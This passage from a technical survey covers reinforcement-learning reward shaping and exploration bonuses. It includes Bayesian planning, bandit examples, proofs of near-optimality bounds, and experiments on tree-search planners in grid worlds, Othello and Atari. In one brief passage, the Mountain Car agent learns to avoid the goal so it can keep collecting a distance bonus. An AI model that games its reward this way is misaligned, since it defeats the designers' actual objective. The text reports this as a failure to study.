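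Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, identify another reason why shaping alone may not help. Even with perfect potentials, an ordinary learning algorithm keeps its original discount factor, so it goes on trying to work out distant consequences that the potentials already take into account. Their method also shortens the agent's horizon. It takes a guess h(s) at the true value of each state and a number λ between 0 and 1, and replaces the reward and the discount factor with

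$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')],\qquad \tilde\gamma=\lambda\gamma.$$

At λ = 1, this is the original problem. At λ = 0, the agent considers only the immediate reward and its guess about the next state, like the one-step planner with leaf evaluation. Training begins with a lower λ and raises it, so that the agent relies less on the guess as it gains experience.

Cheng and colleagues proved that the agent's shortfall is the sum of two parts. One comes from solving the shortened problem imperfectly, and the other, the bias, comes from solving the shortened problem instead of the real one. A smaller λ makes the first part easier to reduce but can increase the second. If every guess is within ε of the true value, the bias is at most

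$$\left(\frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)^{2}\varepsilon.$$

With γ = 0.99, the bound is about 35ε at λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε at λ = 0. Returns in this setting cannot exceed 100, so the bound at λ = 0 is useless unless the guess is almost perfect. The formula explains the trade-off but is too loose to help a designer choose λ.

A guess can be useful even if it comes from a bad policy. In a chain of ten states, Cheng and colleagues took one guess from the values of a random policy and another from those of a short-sighted policy. The random policy earned less from the starting state, but its values followed the same trend as the true ones. With λ = 0.5, the agent found the best policy using the random policy's values but not using the short-sighted policy's.

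They also tested five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs of each method. Shortening the horizon generally sped up learning, while potential-based shaping did worse than the original reward. They attribute this partly to a change in reward scale, to which their learning algorithm was sensitive. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they tuned its schedule for λ separately for each task and guess. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* describes a case that fits their explanation, where a good potential let researchers train directly on hardware with a discount factor of zero, but they had to raise the discount factor again when the potential was too inaccurate.

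Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) show in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* how a rough guess of each state's value can spare an agent from exploring parts of its world. They assume that a state's true value is at most β times the guess. If β is 1.5 and an action leads to a state with a guess of 0.2, that state's true value is at most 0.3. When another action is known to be worth 0.5, the agent can stop trying the first one and ignore every state that it could reach only through that action.

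Their algorithm uses the guess to cap its value estimates and to scale a count-based bonus, a reward for rarely tried actions that shrinks as the agent tries them more. The result is about the information in a potential, not Ng and colleagues' formula, because the algorithm does not add a potential-based reward. The main term in their bound on the total reward lost during learning grows with the square root of the number of states that remain, so ruling out half the states lowers that term by about 29%.

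In their simulations, the guess helped a lot in a maze where the agent started in the middle and one of two corridors was irrelevant. It helped much less in a maze with a single corridor, where there was little to eliminate. Gupta and colleagues made the guesses by multiplying the true values by random factors, which a designer facing a new problem cannot do. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) instead learns potentials from records of earlier behaviour, including that of someone who may have acted on information the agent lacks. It proves a bound for a form of Q-learning that starts from optimistic estimates. Part of that bound grows with the square of the largest potential, so the bound is smaller when the records rule out values near the maximum for every state.

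## Proofs about exploration bonuses as substitutes for Bayesian planning

An action in an unfamiliar world may earn reward now, and the agent may also learn something from it that earns more reward later. A planner that takes its own future learning into account counts both benefits, but it almost always requires too much computation to run. Planners that need less computation leave out the value of learning, and an exploration bonus adds a rough substitute for that value to the reward.

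### Planning over states and beliefs

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each world it might be in. It updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step, and the current ones are its belief, b. It then plans over pairs of states and beliefs:

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Bigl[R_b(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s',b')\Bigr].$$

R_b and P_b are the reward and transition probabilities averaged over the possible worlds, and b′ is the agent's belief after seeing s′. An agent that always takes the maximising action is Bayes-optimal, so no other agent can expect to earn more under the same prior.

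*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat 21 units of food per step. A nearby bush has a 0.1 probability of providing 150 units per step and otherwise provides nothing. Each crossing between the plants subtracts 5 units. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, eating at the weed forever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Checking the bush is worth 600, because the caterpillar will stay if it finds food and return if it doesn't.

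That problem has only five states and two actions, but every step of look-ahead multiplies the branches by up to ten, so a ten-step tree can have ten billion. If the agent knows the rules of its world, it can merge branches that end in the same state, which leaves only five values to store. A Bayesian planner can merge two branches only if they also lead to the same belief, and most don't.

Mean-model planning avoids the problem by replacing b′ with b on the right-hand side of the equation. The planner then works in a single average world, as if the agent would learn nothing more, although the agent still updates its belief and replans after each real step. In the caterpillar's average world, the bush provides 15 units per step, so moving there permanently is worth only 280, and the caterpillar stays on the weed. The planner never considers the plan worth 600, because that plan depends on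 what the caterpillar finds at the bush.

Lidayan and colleagues argue that many common learning methods, including Q-learning, undervalue information in the same way, because they mostly follow whichever policy looks best on the evidence so far.

### A bandit with one unknown arm

A bandit is a problem with one state and several actions, called arms. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.55. The other gives 1 with some unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and under the agent's prior every probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The agent therefore expects an average reward of 0.5 from the unknown arm. That expectation rises to 2/3 if the first try gives 1 and falls to 1/3 if it gives 0.

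With one pull left, the known arm is better. With two, the agent can try the unknown arm, stay with it after a win and switch after a loss, which earns

$$0.5+\tfrac12\times\tfrac23+\tfrac12\times 0.55 = 1.108.$$

Two pulls of the known arm earn 1.10. A mean-model planner expects 0.5 per pull from the unknown arm and 0.55 from the known arm, so it chooses the known arm. Pulling it provides no new information, so the planner never tries the unknown arm, however long its lifetime.

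Suppose the planner also receives a bonus of β/(n+1) for pulling the unknown arm, where n is the number of times it has already pulled that arm. It tries the arm if 0.5 + β is more than 0.55, so β must be above 0.05. After a loss it should switch to the known arm, which requires 1/3 + β/2 to be less than 0.55, so β must be below 0.433. Any value in between produces the best behaviour for two pulls. If the agent has only one pull, the same bonus lowers its expected reward from 0.55 to 0.5.

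| Pulls in the lifetime | Known arm every time | Unknown arm first, then the best choices | β that produces the best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | Below 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.108 | 0.05 to 0.433 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.725 | 0.05 to 0.15 |

A third pull makes trying the unknown arm much more valuable, but it also narrows the range for β. After a win and a loss, the unknown arm's average is back to 0.5 with one pull left, so the agent should switch. The bonus is then β/3, which must be below 0.05. The formula counts only past pulls, whereas the value of learning also depends on how many pulls remain.

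An exact bonus exists for bandits with independent arms, discounted rewards and an endless lifetime. Each arm has a Gittins index, defined by comparing the arm with a fixed reward per step. The index is the highest fixed reward at which the agent would still be willing to try the arm first, if it could switch to the fixed reward at any later time. A Bayes-optimal agent always pulls the arm with the highest index, so the exact bonus is the index minus the arm's current estimated average reward.

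Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent tries the unknown arm once, then keeps it forever after a win or takes the constant payment forever after a loss. This plan breaks even when the payment is 0.636. The best plan does at least as well, so the index is at least 0.636 and the exact bonus is at least 0.136. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, note that the index method doesn't extend to problems with several states.

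### Two standards for a good learner

Theorems about larger worlds compare the agent with one of two ideals. An agent is near-optimal in the true world if it does almost as well as one that knew the world's rules from the start. It is near-Bayes-optimal if it does almost as well as a Bayes-optimal agent with the same belief. In both cases the usual theorem has the form

$$V^{\text{agent}} \ge V^{\text{ideal}} - \varepsilon$$

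with probability at least 1 − δ, on all but a limited number of steps. The limit is a polynomial in quantities such as the number of states and actions. The bad steps can come at any time, including after a long stretch of good behaviour.

The two ideals differ on when an agent should stop exploring. After one loss on the unknown arm of the bandit, an agent with one pull left should take the known arm, which is the optimal choice by the Bayesian standard. But there is still a 0.45², or about 20%, chance that the unknown arm's win probability is above 0.55, in which case the choice is a mistake in the true world.

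An impatient caterpillar makes the same kind of mistake forever. At γ = 0.5, staying at the weed is worth 42 and checking the bush is worth only 13.6, so the Bayes-optimal caterpillar never moves. In one world out of ten, this means it never finds food that is nearby.

The Bayesian standard is closer to the optimal reward problem because both count the reward an agent gives up to explore. The true-world standard suits a designer who doubts the prior or cares mainly about how the agent behaves after it has learned for a long time.

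Neither standard protects the agent from disasters, because both compare it with the ideal from its current state onwards. If the agent falls into a pit with no exit, the fatal step counts as one of the many mistakes the theorems allow, and every later step counts as optimal because the agent's actions no longer make a difference.

### Bonuses based on counts

Strehl and Littman's method, published in full in 2008, plans in the world that best fits the agent's observations and adds β/√n to the reward for an action the agent has taken n times in the current state. With a suitable β, the agent is near-optimal in the true world, whichever world that is. The error in an average of n observations is typically proportional to 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks at this rate can stay at least as large as the error.

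The proof relies on optimism. Suppose the bonus is large enough that the agent never underestimates an action, and that the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. If that estimate is nearly right, the action is nearly as good as the best one. If the estimate is much too high, the agent's plan must lead to something it has rarely tried, and trying it will shrink the bonus. The agent can be badly wrong only a limited number of times, because each action in each state needs only so many tries before its bonus becomes small.

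Kolter and Ng use a bonus that shrinks faster, β/(1+n). They assume that the agent knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, and has an independent Dirichlet prior. Such an agent separately counts the outcomes of each action in each state, starting with a few imaginary observations that represent the prior. The n in this bonus includes the imaginary observations.

The faster rate works because an ideal Bayesian agent gains less from each new observation. Kolter and Ng show that after n observations, one more changes the predicted probabilities of the outcomes by at most 2/(1+n) in total. The hundredth observation can therefore shift them by at most 0.02. An agent that plans H steps ahead can't gain much from such a small change, and β = 2H² is enough to cover the gain.

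With that β, the agent is near-Bayes-optimal on all but about

$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}$$

steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For five states, two actions, H = 6 and ε = 0.1, the fraction alone comes to about 47 million. The result shows how the difficulty grows with the size of the problem, but it gives no useful forecast for a short lifetime.

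Kolter and Ng also proved that a fast-shrinking bonus can't meet the true-world standard. Their proof uses a bandit with two arms. The first pays 1 with a probability of 0.75, which the agent doesn't know, and the second always pays slightly less than 0.75. After a run of bad luck, the first arm's average plus its bonus can fall below the second arm's payment. The agent then switches to the second arm and never returns, because it learns nothing more about the first.

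This can happen with any bonus that is at most β/nᵖ with p above 1/2, because such a bonus shrinks faster than the typical error in the average. With the 1/n bonus and β = 1, the proof shows a more than 15% chance of getting stuck when the arms differ by about 0.045. Kolter and Ng point out that Bayes-optimal agents can get stuck in the same way. They also describe the example as fairly extreme, and the loss on each pull is small.

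### Corrections and an alternative

Araya-López, Thomas and Buffet (2012), in *Near-Optimal BRL using Optimistic Local Transitions*, report errors in Kolter and Ng's proof that the 1/n bonus is near-Bayes-optimal. They call the errors "rectifiable" and say they discussed them with Kolter and Ng. They also produced their own analysis for endless lifetimes with discounting, which keeps β at 2H² or more and allows a number of bad steps that grows with

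$$\frac{|S|\,|A|\,H^4}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

So the main conclusion survives, though the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) still gives the theorem in its original form.

Araya-López and colleagues make the model optimistic rather than changing the reward, because in their setting the agent knows the rewards and is unsure only about what its actions do. For each action, the planner picks the next state with the highest value and adds η imaginary observations of the action leading to that state. The bound for this method has H² in place of H⁴.

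In the two-pull bandit, one imaginary win is the right amount. It raises the unknown arm's average from 0.5 to 2/3, so the agent tries the arm. After a real loss, it raises the average only from 1/3 to 1/2, so the agent switches. The estimate can never exceed 1, however many wins the designer adds, whereas a reward bonus has no such limit. The drawback of imaginary wins is that the planner has to consider every possible next state for every action, which multiplies the work of each update by the number of states.

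### Deriving a bonus from the variance of a belief

A count-based bonus ignores most of the information a prior may contain. An agent that knows all the doors in a building work the same way can learn how they work by opening one, but the bonus still rewards it for testing each door. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) proposes basing the bonus on the variance of the agent's belief instead.

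Their derivation starts from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity X lands far from its mean μ. If X has variance σ², then

$$\Pr(|X-\mu|\ge\eta)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{\eta^2}.$$

Let X be the true probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The agent doesn't know it, but its belief gives X a mean, which is the probability in the mean model, and a variance σ²(s′). Adding the inequality up over all next states shows that the chance of any of these probabilities being wrong by η or more is at most

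$$\frac{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2(s')}{\eta^2}.$$

Suppose the designer accepts a failure chance of ρ. Setting the fraction equal to ρ and solving for η gives

$$\eta=\frac{1}{\sqrt\rho}\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2(s')}.$$

It remains to convert an error in probabilities into an error in value. With rewards between 0 and 1, no state is worth more than 1/(1−γ). There are S possible next states, each with a probability that may be wrong by η, and their values are one step away, which adds a factor of γ. The planner can therefore undervalue the action by at most γSη/(1−γ) because of its transition probabilities. The same inequality covers unknown rewards, whose standard deviation is σ_R, and the full bonus is

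$$\frac{1}{\sqrt\rho}\left(\sigma_R+\frac{\gamma S}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\sum_{s'}\sigma^2(s')}\right).$$

This makes the mean-model planner optimistic with high probability, and the rest of the proof follows the argument for Strehl and Littman's bonus. Let C(s,a) be the number of tries needed to bring the bonus for action a in state s below ε(1−γ)²/4. Sorg and colleagues prove that the agent is within 4ε of optimal in the true world on all but about

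$$\frac{\sum_{s,a}C(s,a)}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2}$$

steps, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof is for a version of the agent that recalculates its plan only when it has tried some action often enough. It also assumes that experience with one action never increases the number of tries another one needs.

With an independent Dirichlet prior, the sum of the variances after n observations is

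$$\sum_{s'}\frac{P(s')\,(1-P(s'))}{n+1}\le\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Its square root shrinks like 1/√n, so the variance bonus is then nearly the same as Strehl and Littman's, though slightly smaller when some outcomes are much more likely than others.

Suppose instead that the prior covers only deterministic worlds, so an untried action will always lead to the same state, and the agent considers two states equally likely. Each transition probability is either 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4, and the square root of the summed variances is about 0.71. One try reveals which state the action leads to and brings the bonus to zero. For five states, two actions, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the theorem requires at most one try per action in each state with this prior, compared with about 65 trillion with the Dirichlet prior.

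The variance measures the agent's uncertainty about the rules of its world, not the randomness in that world. Once an agent is sure that a coin is fair, it gets no bonus for flipping the coin, even though it can't predict the result. What the agent sees elsewhere can also lower or raise the bonus for an action it hasn't tried. Sorg and colleagues tested this in the Wumpus game, where a smell in one cave is evidence about what is in neighbouring caves.

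| Bonus | How it shrinks | Standard it meets | What the proof assumes about the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strehl and Littman's | 1/√n | Near-optimal in any true world | No prior needed |
| Kolter and Ng's | 1/n | Near-Bayes-optimal | Independent Dirichlet |
| Sorg and colleagues' | With the standard deviation of the belief | Near-optimal in a true world drawn at random from the prior | The variance shrinks with experience |

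The guarantee in the last row is weaker than the one in the first. If the prior gives almost no probability to the world the agent is in, the variance can be close to zero while the mean model is badly wrong, and the agent will have little reason to check.

### The constants in the theorems are too large

In the two-pull bandit, we can compare the β that the theorems require with the β that works. In Kolter and Ng's method, the uniform prior counts as two imaginary observations, so the bonus is β/3 for the first pull of the unknown arm and β/4 for the second. The useful range for β is 0.15 to 0.867. Their theorem sets β to 2H², which is 8 even if we count each pull as a single step.

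For the variance bonus, the standard deviation of the belief is 0.289 at the start and 0.236 after a loss, so the bonus's multiplier must lie between 0.173 and 0.919. But the theorem's formula gives 8.9 with δ = 0.1. In both cases the agent pulls the unknown arm twice whatever happens and earns 1.0 on average, less than the 1.10 it would earn with no bonus. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they allow far more than two bad pulls.

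In practice, experimenters tune β. In Kolter and Ng's chain world, a β of 2.5 worked best, while the theorem required 72. Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013) object in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* that a designer usually can't tune a bonus this way, because the agent is supposed to face a world that nobody knows yet. They add that methods built to meet the true-world standard over-explore even when the prior already contains the needed information.

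Their own method, like Araya-López and colleagues', adds imaginary observations, but it adjusts the number to the agent's current uncertainty. Its bound on bad steps is lower, though they define bad steps relative to a weaker standard, a Bayesian planner that ignores sequences of events to which it assigns very low probability. They also concede that the method does worse than its rivals when the prior is badly wrong.

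These theorems therefore support the form of each bonus much better than its size. They show why a bonus should shrink with experience and how fast, but the designer of a short-lived agent still has to find β by simulation, as in the optimal reward problem.

### Which bonuses leave Bayes-optimal behaviour unchanged

Lidayan and colleagues put exploration bonuses and reward shaping into one framework. They split the value of being in a state with a given history of experience into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the state would be worth to a Bayes-optimal agent that had learned nothing yet. The value of information is the difference that the agent's experience makes to that worth.

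We can calculate both values for a caterpillar that has checked the bush and returned to the weed. The value of opportunity there is 600. If the caterpillar found food, its position is worth 2,845, so the information is worth 2,245. If the bush was empty, its position is worth 420 and the information is worth −180, because the caterpillar can no longer hope to find food there. On average the information is worth 62.5. A novelty bonus would be the same in both cases, so it can only match the value of information on average.

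Count-based bonuses stand in for the information part of the value, and a bonus for getting closer to a goal stands in for the opportunity part. Lidayan and colleagues say the variance bonus stands in for both, because it draws the agent towards actions that might be very good. A bonus fails when it tracks the wrong thing. For example, an agent rewarded for seeing what it can't predict may sit in front of a television showing random images, although the images teach it nothing useful.

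They then extend Ng, Harada and Russell's shaping theorem to learning agents. The potential φ may now depend on the whole history h of states, actions and rewards, and the bonus for the latest step is

$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1}).$$

They prove that a bonus preserves Bayes-optimal behaviour in every problem if and only if it has this form. The same telescoping sum as before shows that the form is sufficient. To show that it is necessary, they take a bonus without this form and build a small world with two actions in which the bonus reverses the agent's choice.

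The theorem needs one more condition, which the paper's definition leaves out: the potential must stay bounded. Each history has only one predecessor, so a designer can start with any bonus at all and work forwards, setting

$$\phi(h_t)=\frac{F(h_t)+\phi(h_{t-1})}{\gamma}.$$

An agent with γ = 0.9 could receive a bonus of 1 each time it pulls a particular lever. As it keeps pulling, the potential grows without limit, from 0 to 1.11, 2.35, 3.72 and so on. With this potential, the bonus has the required form, but it can still change which lever is best. The proof drops the last term of the telescoping sum, which is safe if the potentials are bounded.

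The count-based bonuses and the variance bonus both fail this test, because an agent can collect more of them by exploring more. They change the agent's policy, which helps a mean-model planner because such a planner leaves out the value of learning. A Bayesian planner already includes that value, so adding the bonus would make it count learning twice and explore too much.

### History-based potentials for limited planners

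Unlimited Bayesian planners need no help, so the theorem matters in practice only if potentials of this kind also help limited ones. In principle they do. Suppose the potential is the Bayes-optimal value of the pulls that remain, and the planner looks one pull ahead but does update its belief for that pull. With two pulls left in the bandit, the shaped rewards are

$$\text{unknown: } 0.5+0.608-1.108=0,\qquad \text{known: } 0.55+0.55-1.108=-0.008.$$

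The planner tries the unknown arm. With one pull left, it compares 0.5 − 0.55 = −0.05 with 0.55 − 0.55 = 0 and takes the known arm. Unlike β/(n+1), this bonus produces the right choice for both lifetimes, but the designer has to solve the Bayesian problem first.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, tried a potential that takes less computation. They ran a mean-model planner with the 1/n bonus and used its values as the potential for a look-ahead search that updates beliefs. The search keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each branch, and they proved that subtracting the potential from both bounds doesn't change which branches the search expands.

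Kim and colleagues therefore subtracted the potential only from the lower bound, and subtracted a constant from the upper bound. For any given tree, shaping doesn't change the final choice of action, so the potential only affects which branches the search examines. They report large improvements on standard test problems. Their method is also safer than adding the 1/n bonus to the reward, because with their method an exaggerated bonus wastes search time but doesn't make a bad action look good.

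Lidayan and colleagues bound the loss of a planner that updates beliefs but stops after k steps. If potentials never exceed φ_max in size and rewards never exceed R_max, the shaped planner falls short of the Bayes-optimal return by at most

$$2\gamma^k\left(\phi_{\max}+\frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With γ = 0.9, φ_max = 10 and R_max = 1, this bound on the loss is 0.2 for a planner that looks 50 steps ahead and 13 for one that looks 10 steps ahead. The largest possible loss is 20. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for short-sighted planners, which most need help.

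### Bonuses that fade during training

Most learning agents don't plan over beliefs. They practise a task over many episodes and settle on a policy that depends only on the current state. A history-dependent potential could mislead such an agent, because the potential changes during training.

Lidayan and colleagues prove that if the potential is bounded and never decreases, a policy that maximises the shaped return will, in the long run, also be nearly optimal for the objective reward. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on no policy can gain more than a tiny advantage from the bonus within an episode. The theorem doesn't establish when this happens or whether the agent will find a policy that maximises the shaped return.

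One experiment tested this with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, using the number of different levers tried so far as the potential. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus and still settled on the right one. A bonus for varied behaviour, which doesn't fade, made the agent switch back and forth between the rewarding lever and the others.

The proof assumes that all episodes have the same length. Once the potential levels off at a value c, the bonus becomes (γ−1)c at every step, which is a penalty of 1 per step when c = 100 and γ = 0.99. An agent that can end an episode early can escape this penalty. Lidayan and colleagues fix this by adding the bonuses for the missing steps to the last step of a shortened episode.

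They used this fix in Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Rewarding the car for its distance from the bottom taught it to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting the bonus. Using the current distance as an ordinary potential did no harm but didn't speed up learning, possibly because the car lost the reward each time it rolled back. When they based the potential on the greatest distance reached so far in training, the car learned to reach the goal sooner, on average over ten runs, and didn't learn to avoid it.

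## Experiments that vary planning depth and tree search

A planner with too little depth stops searching before it reaches any objective reward. Sorg and colleagues measured how much an internal reward can make up for this by running one planner at every depth from 0 to 9, in a world small enough that we can work out the best possible score by hand.

### Three corridors and a worm

The world is a 3 × 3 grid whose rows are corridors, separated by walls except in the left-hand column. The agent, a bird, can move in four directions or eat. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. Each worm is worth an objective reward of 1. The bird sees the whole grid, so its only limit is planning depth, though the same internal reward also helps a bird that can't see the worm.

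A bird that always takes the shortest route eats a worm every 6.3 steps on average, or about 0.158 worms per step, while a bird that acts at random eats about 0.006 per step. The longest trip takes six moves and a bite, and the reward arrives one step later, so a planner needs a depth of 8 to find the worm from anywhere.

Suppose the planner has a depth of 3, the bird is at the end of the top corridor, and the worm is at the end of the bottom one. Every three-step plan earns zero reward, so the planner picks one of its five actions at random. Four of those actions leave the bird where it is. If the bird does step left, it is then just as likely to step back as to go on.

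Sorg and colleagues added a recency bonus:

$$R(s,a)=\beta_O\,\phi_O(s)+\beta_c\left(1-\frac{1}{c(s,a)}\right)$$

Here φ_O(s) is 1 just after a meal and 0 otherwise, and c(s,a) is the number of steps since the bird last took action a in state s. The term in brackets is 0 for an action the bird took there one step ago, 0.5 after two steps and 0.9 after ten. A bird that has just bumped into the end wall gets no bonus for immediately doing it again, so it tries other actions, and soon only the move that leads out still has a high bonus. The bonus contains no information about where the worm is, but it keeps the bird moving through the corridors until the worm is within reach of the search and the reward for eating can guide the bird.

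A count-based bonus would be a poor substitute because it fades. The worm keeps moving, so the bird has to keep searching for as long as it lives, and with a fading bonus it would eventually go back to acting at random.

While it plans, the bird treats the current bonuses as fixed, so it doesn't foresee that an action's bonus will drop sharply once it takes that action. It recalculates all the bonuses after every real step.

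### The gain at each depth

For each depth, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best pair of weights using lifetimes of 10,000 steps. They then compared the resulting reward with the objective reward over 200 runs of 200,000 steps each.

At depth 0, both birds acted at random. At depths 8 and 9, the objective reward already produced the best possible behaviour, so the bonus added nothing. The bonus helped at the depths in between, most of all in the middle. Sometimes a planner with the bonus did at least as well as one that searched two steps deeper without it. In a plain search tree with five actions, two more steps multiply the number of paths by at least 25.

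The results at the two extremes of depth were guaranteed, because a planner of depth 0 ignores its reward and an optimal planner can't improve. The main finding is the size of the gain at intermediate depths, which depends on the planner used for comparison. A planner that breaks ties at random explores very badly, and a designer could have replaced the random choice with a systematic sweep of the corridors without changing the reward. Planning more deeply would also take little computation in a world this small, because the planner could store a value for every state.

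Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, replaced the trial-and-error search with a gradient method that adjusts the reward weights during a single lifetime. The method uses the agent's own experience to estimate how a small change in each weight would affect the objective reward. In a version of the foraging world where moves sometimes fail, planners with half the necessary depth reached optimal performance using this method.

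### Three errors in sampling planners

The bird's planner makes only one error, stopping too early. By the leaf-evaluation lemma, a potential built from true values would have corrected that error at least as well as any recency bonus. Planners for larger problems have to sample, which adds two more errors. Sorg and colleagues separated the effects of the three errors by comparing planners that make one, two or all of them.

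Sparse Sampling's estimates are noisy because it draws only a few next states for each action. Suppose a move beside a pit has a 10% chance of ending in the pit, and the planner draws two samples. It misses the pit 81% of the time and rates the move as safe. Another 18% of the time, one sample lands in the pit, and the planner estimates the risk at 50%. Each extra level of the tree adds more of these errors.

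A related effect in board games is called search pathology. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), deeper searches can increase the errors in a program's estimates of positions, although this seldom happens in practice.

UCT, which simulates complete paths, makes both of these errors and adds a third. Once it has tried every action in a state at a given depth, it picks the one with the highest value of

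$$Q(s,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\log n(s)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where Q is the average return of the simulations so far, n(s) is the number of visits to the state and n(s,a) is the number of times the planner tried the action there. The second term sends some simulations to neglected actions. It is not an internal reward, because it affects only which paths the planner simulates, and the agent's final choice depends on the averages.

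UCT's averages include the planner's early mistakes. Suppose a state is worth 1 if the agent makes the right move next and 0 if it doesn't. If the planner makes the wrong move in three of the first ten simulations, UCT values the state at 0.7, and a safe alternative worth 0.8 looks better. Sorg and colleagues call this search control bias. It disappears with unlimited simulations, but it can be severe on long paths. With four actions there are 256 possible sequences of four moves, so a planner that simulates 100 paths can't try them all. Unless different sequences lead to the same states, most of its later moves are random.

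### Marble Maze

Sorg and colleagues used Marble Maze to compare general rewards with leaf values, which act only at the end of a path. The maze is a 5 × 5 grid with eight pits and with the start and goal in opposite corners. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing for falling into a pit, and either event returns it to the start. Each run used a different random maze, and the agent learned its model from experience.

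The comparison covered four kinds of help for the planner:

- a general reward, with a separate number for every combination of state, action and next state
- leaf values that the gradient method adjusted to suit the planner
- leaf values from SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that estimates returns from experience
- the true value of every state

In the test of Sparse Sampling, 20% of moves failed and sent the agent sideways. The planner drew two samples per action. With the objective reward alone, deeper search improved performance. With true values at the leaves, deeper search reduced performance, and a planner of depth 1 beat one of depth 3. The true values already accounted for rewards beyond the search depth, so two more steps of search mainly added noise. Planners with general rewards came close to optimal behaviour at every depth.

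In the UCT experiment, Sorg and colleagues made all moves reliable, which removed the sampling noise but left the search control bias. The planner simulated 100 paths per decision. True leaf values again helped less as the paths grew longer, and a horizon of 5 beat a horizon of 15. At a horizon of 5, leaf values tuned to the planner beat the true ones. General rewards stayed near optimal at every horizon tested.

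This fits the explanation based on paths, but the general rewards also had the advantage of more numbers to set, with several for each square, while the leaf values had only one for each of the 25 squares. Sorg's Theorem 5.3 shows that a table of rewards for states and actions is large enough to store a complete policy, and such a policy would be near optimal whatever the planner did.

### Othello

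Sorg's dissertation removes that advantage in a test on the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions. Both kinds of reward had the same 64 weights, one for each square, counted as positive when black holds the square and negative when white does. With w·φ(s) for the weighted sum in position s, they were

$$\text{general: } R_O+w\cdot\phi(s'),\qquad \text{potential-based: } R_O+w\cdot\phi(s')-w\cdot\phi(s).$$

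The only difference is the last term. Suppose a corner has a weight of 0.1, and black takes it on the fourth move of a 16-move path and keeps it. The general reward adds 0.1 for each of the 13 positions from then on, or 1.3 in total. The potential adds 0.1 in total, the same as if black had taken the corner on the last move. The general reward may work better with UCT's long paths because it also counts early positions, which depend on only a few nearly random moves, while the last position depends on many.

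The agent played black against a fixed white opponent that used the same planner and horizon, and the objective reward. A win earned 1 and a draw 0.5. Both sides simulated 100 paths per move, and black's weights improved over 50,000 games. The baselines were leaf values from the gradient method, from SARSA, and from a separate program that had played a million games against itself.

| Horizon | Share of a typical game | Did the general reward beat the best leaf values? |
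|---|---|---|
| 2 | One move and the reply | No |
| 16 | About a quarter | Yes |
| 32 | About half | No |

At a horizon of 2, early mistakes have little room to build up, so a reward that corrects them along the path has little to correct. Sorg suggests that at a horizon of 32 the simulations are too misleading for either kind of reward to repair. Sorg expects the advantage to return with more simulated paths, but the dissertation doesn't test this.

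The scores at different horizons aren't directly comparable because the opponents differ too, so Sorg also played the trained horizon-16 agent against the horizon-2 opponent. It scored about 0.94 per game, while the horizon-2 agent with leaf values from self-play scored 0.88 against the same opponent. The deeper agent lost about half as many points. The general reward therefore produced the stronger program, but part of the difference may come from the search, since each of the deeper agent's simulated paths was eight times as long.

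The SARSA leaf values improved at first and then got worse, at horizons of both 16 and 32. According to Sorg, this happened because SARSA is designed to learn the true value of each position, and the true values are not the best ones for this planner. The gradient method evaluates the weights by how well the planner plays with them, and its results improved steadily at every horizon. As in Marble Maze, a designer seems to do better by fitting the numbers to the planner than by making them accurate.

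### Bonuses learned from Atari screens

All these rewards relied on features that a person had chosen. In *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Guo, Singh and colleagues (2016) instead trained a neural network to produce the bonus from the last four screens of an Atari game. The network output one number for each action, and the planner added it to the change in the game score.

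The planner was UCT, which used the game's emulator as a perfect model. It simulated 100 paths, each covering 100 frames, or less than two seconds of play. Training lasted for at most 5,000 games or a million steps and changed only the bonus. Guo and colleagues then tested the planner on 20 games with the network fixed.

The bonus significantly raised the score in 18 of 25 games, and by more than ten times in four of them. It also raised the time per decision from 200 to 300 milliseconds. For a fair comparison, Guo and colleagues gave the planner without a bonus slightly more time than this, and spent it on either paths twice as long or twice as many paths. In 15 of the 18 games, the bonus beat both. Some of the mean scores were:

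| Game | Score only | With learned bonus | Score only, longer paths | Score only, more paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarGunner | 21,050 | 826,785 | 33,000 | 22,755 |
| Q\*Bert | 2,706 | 47,599 | 6,444 | 4,456 |
| Breakout | 48 | 746 | 516 | 79 |
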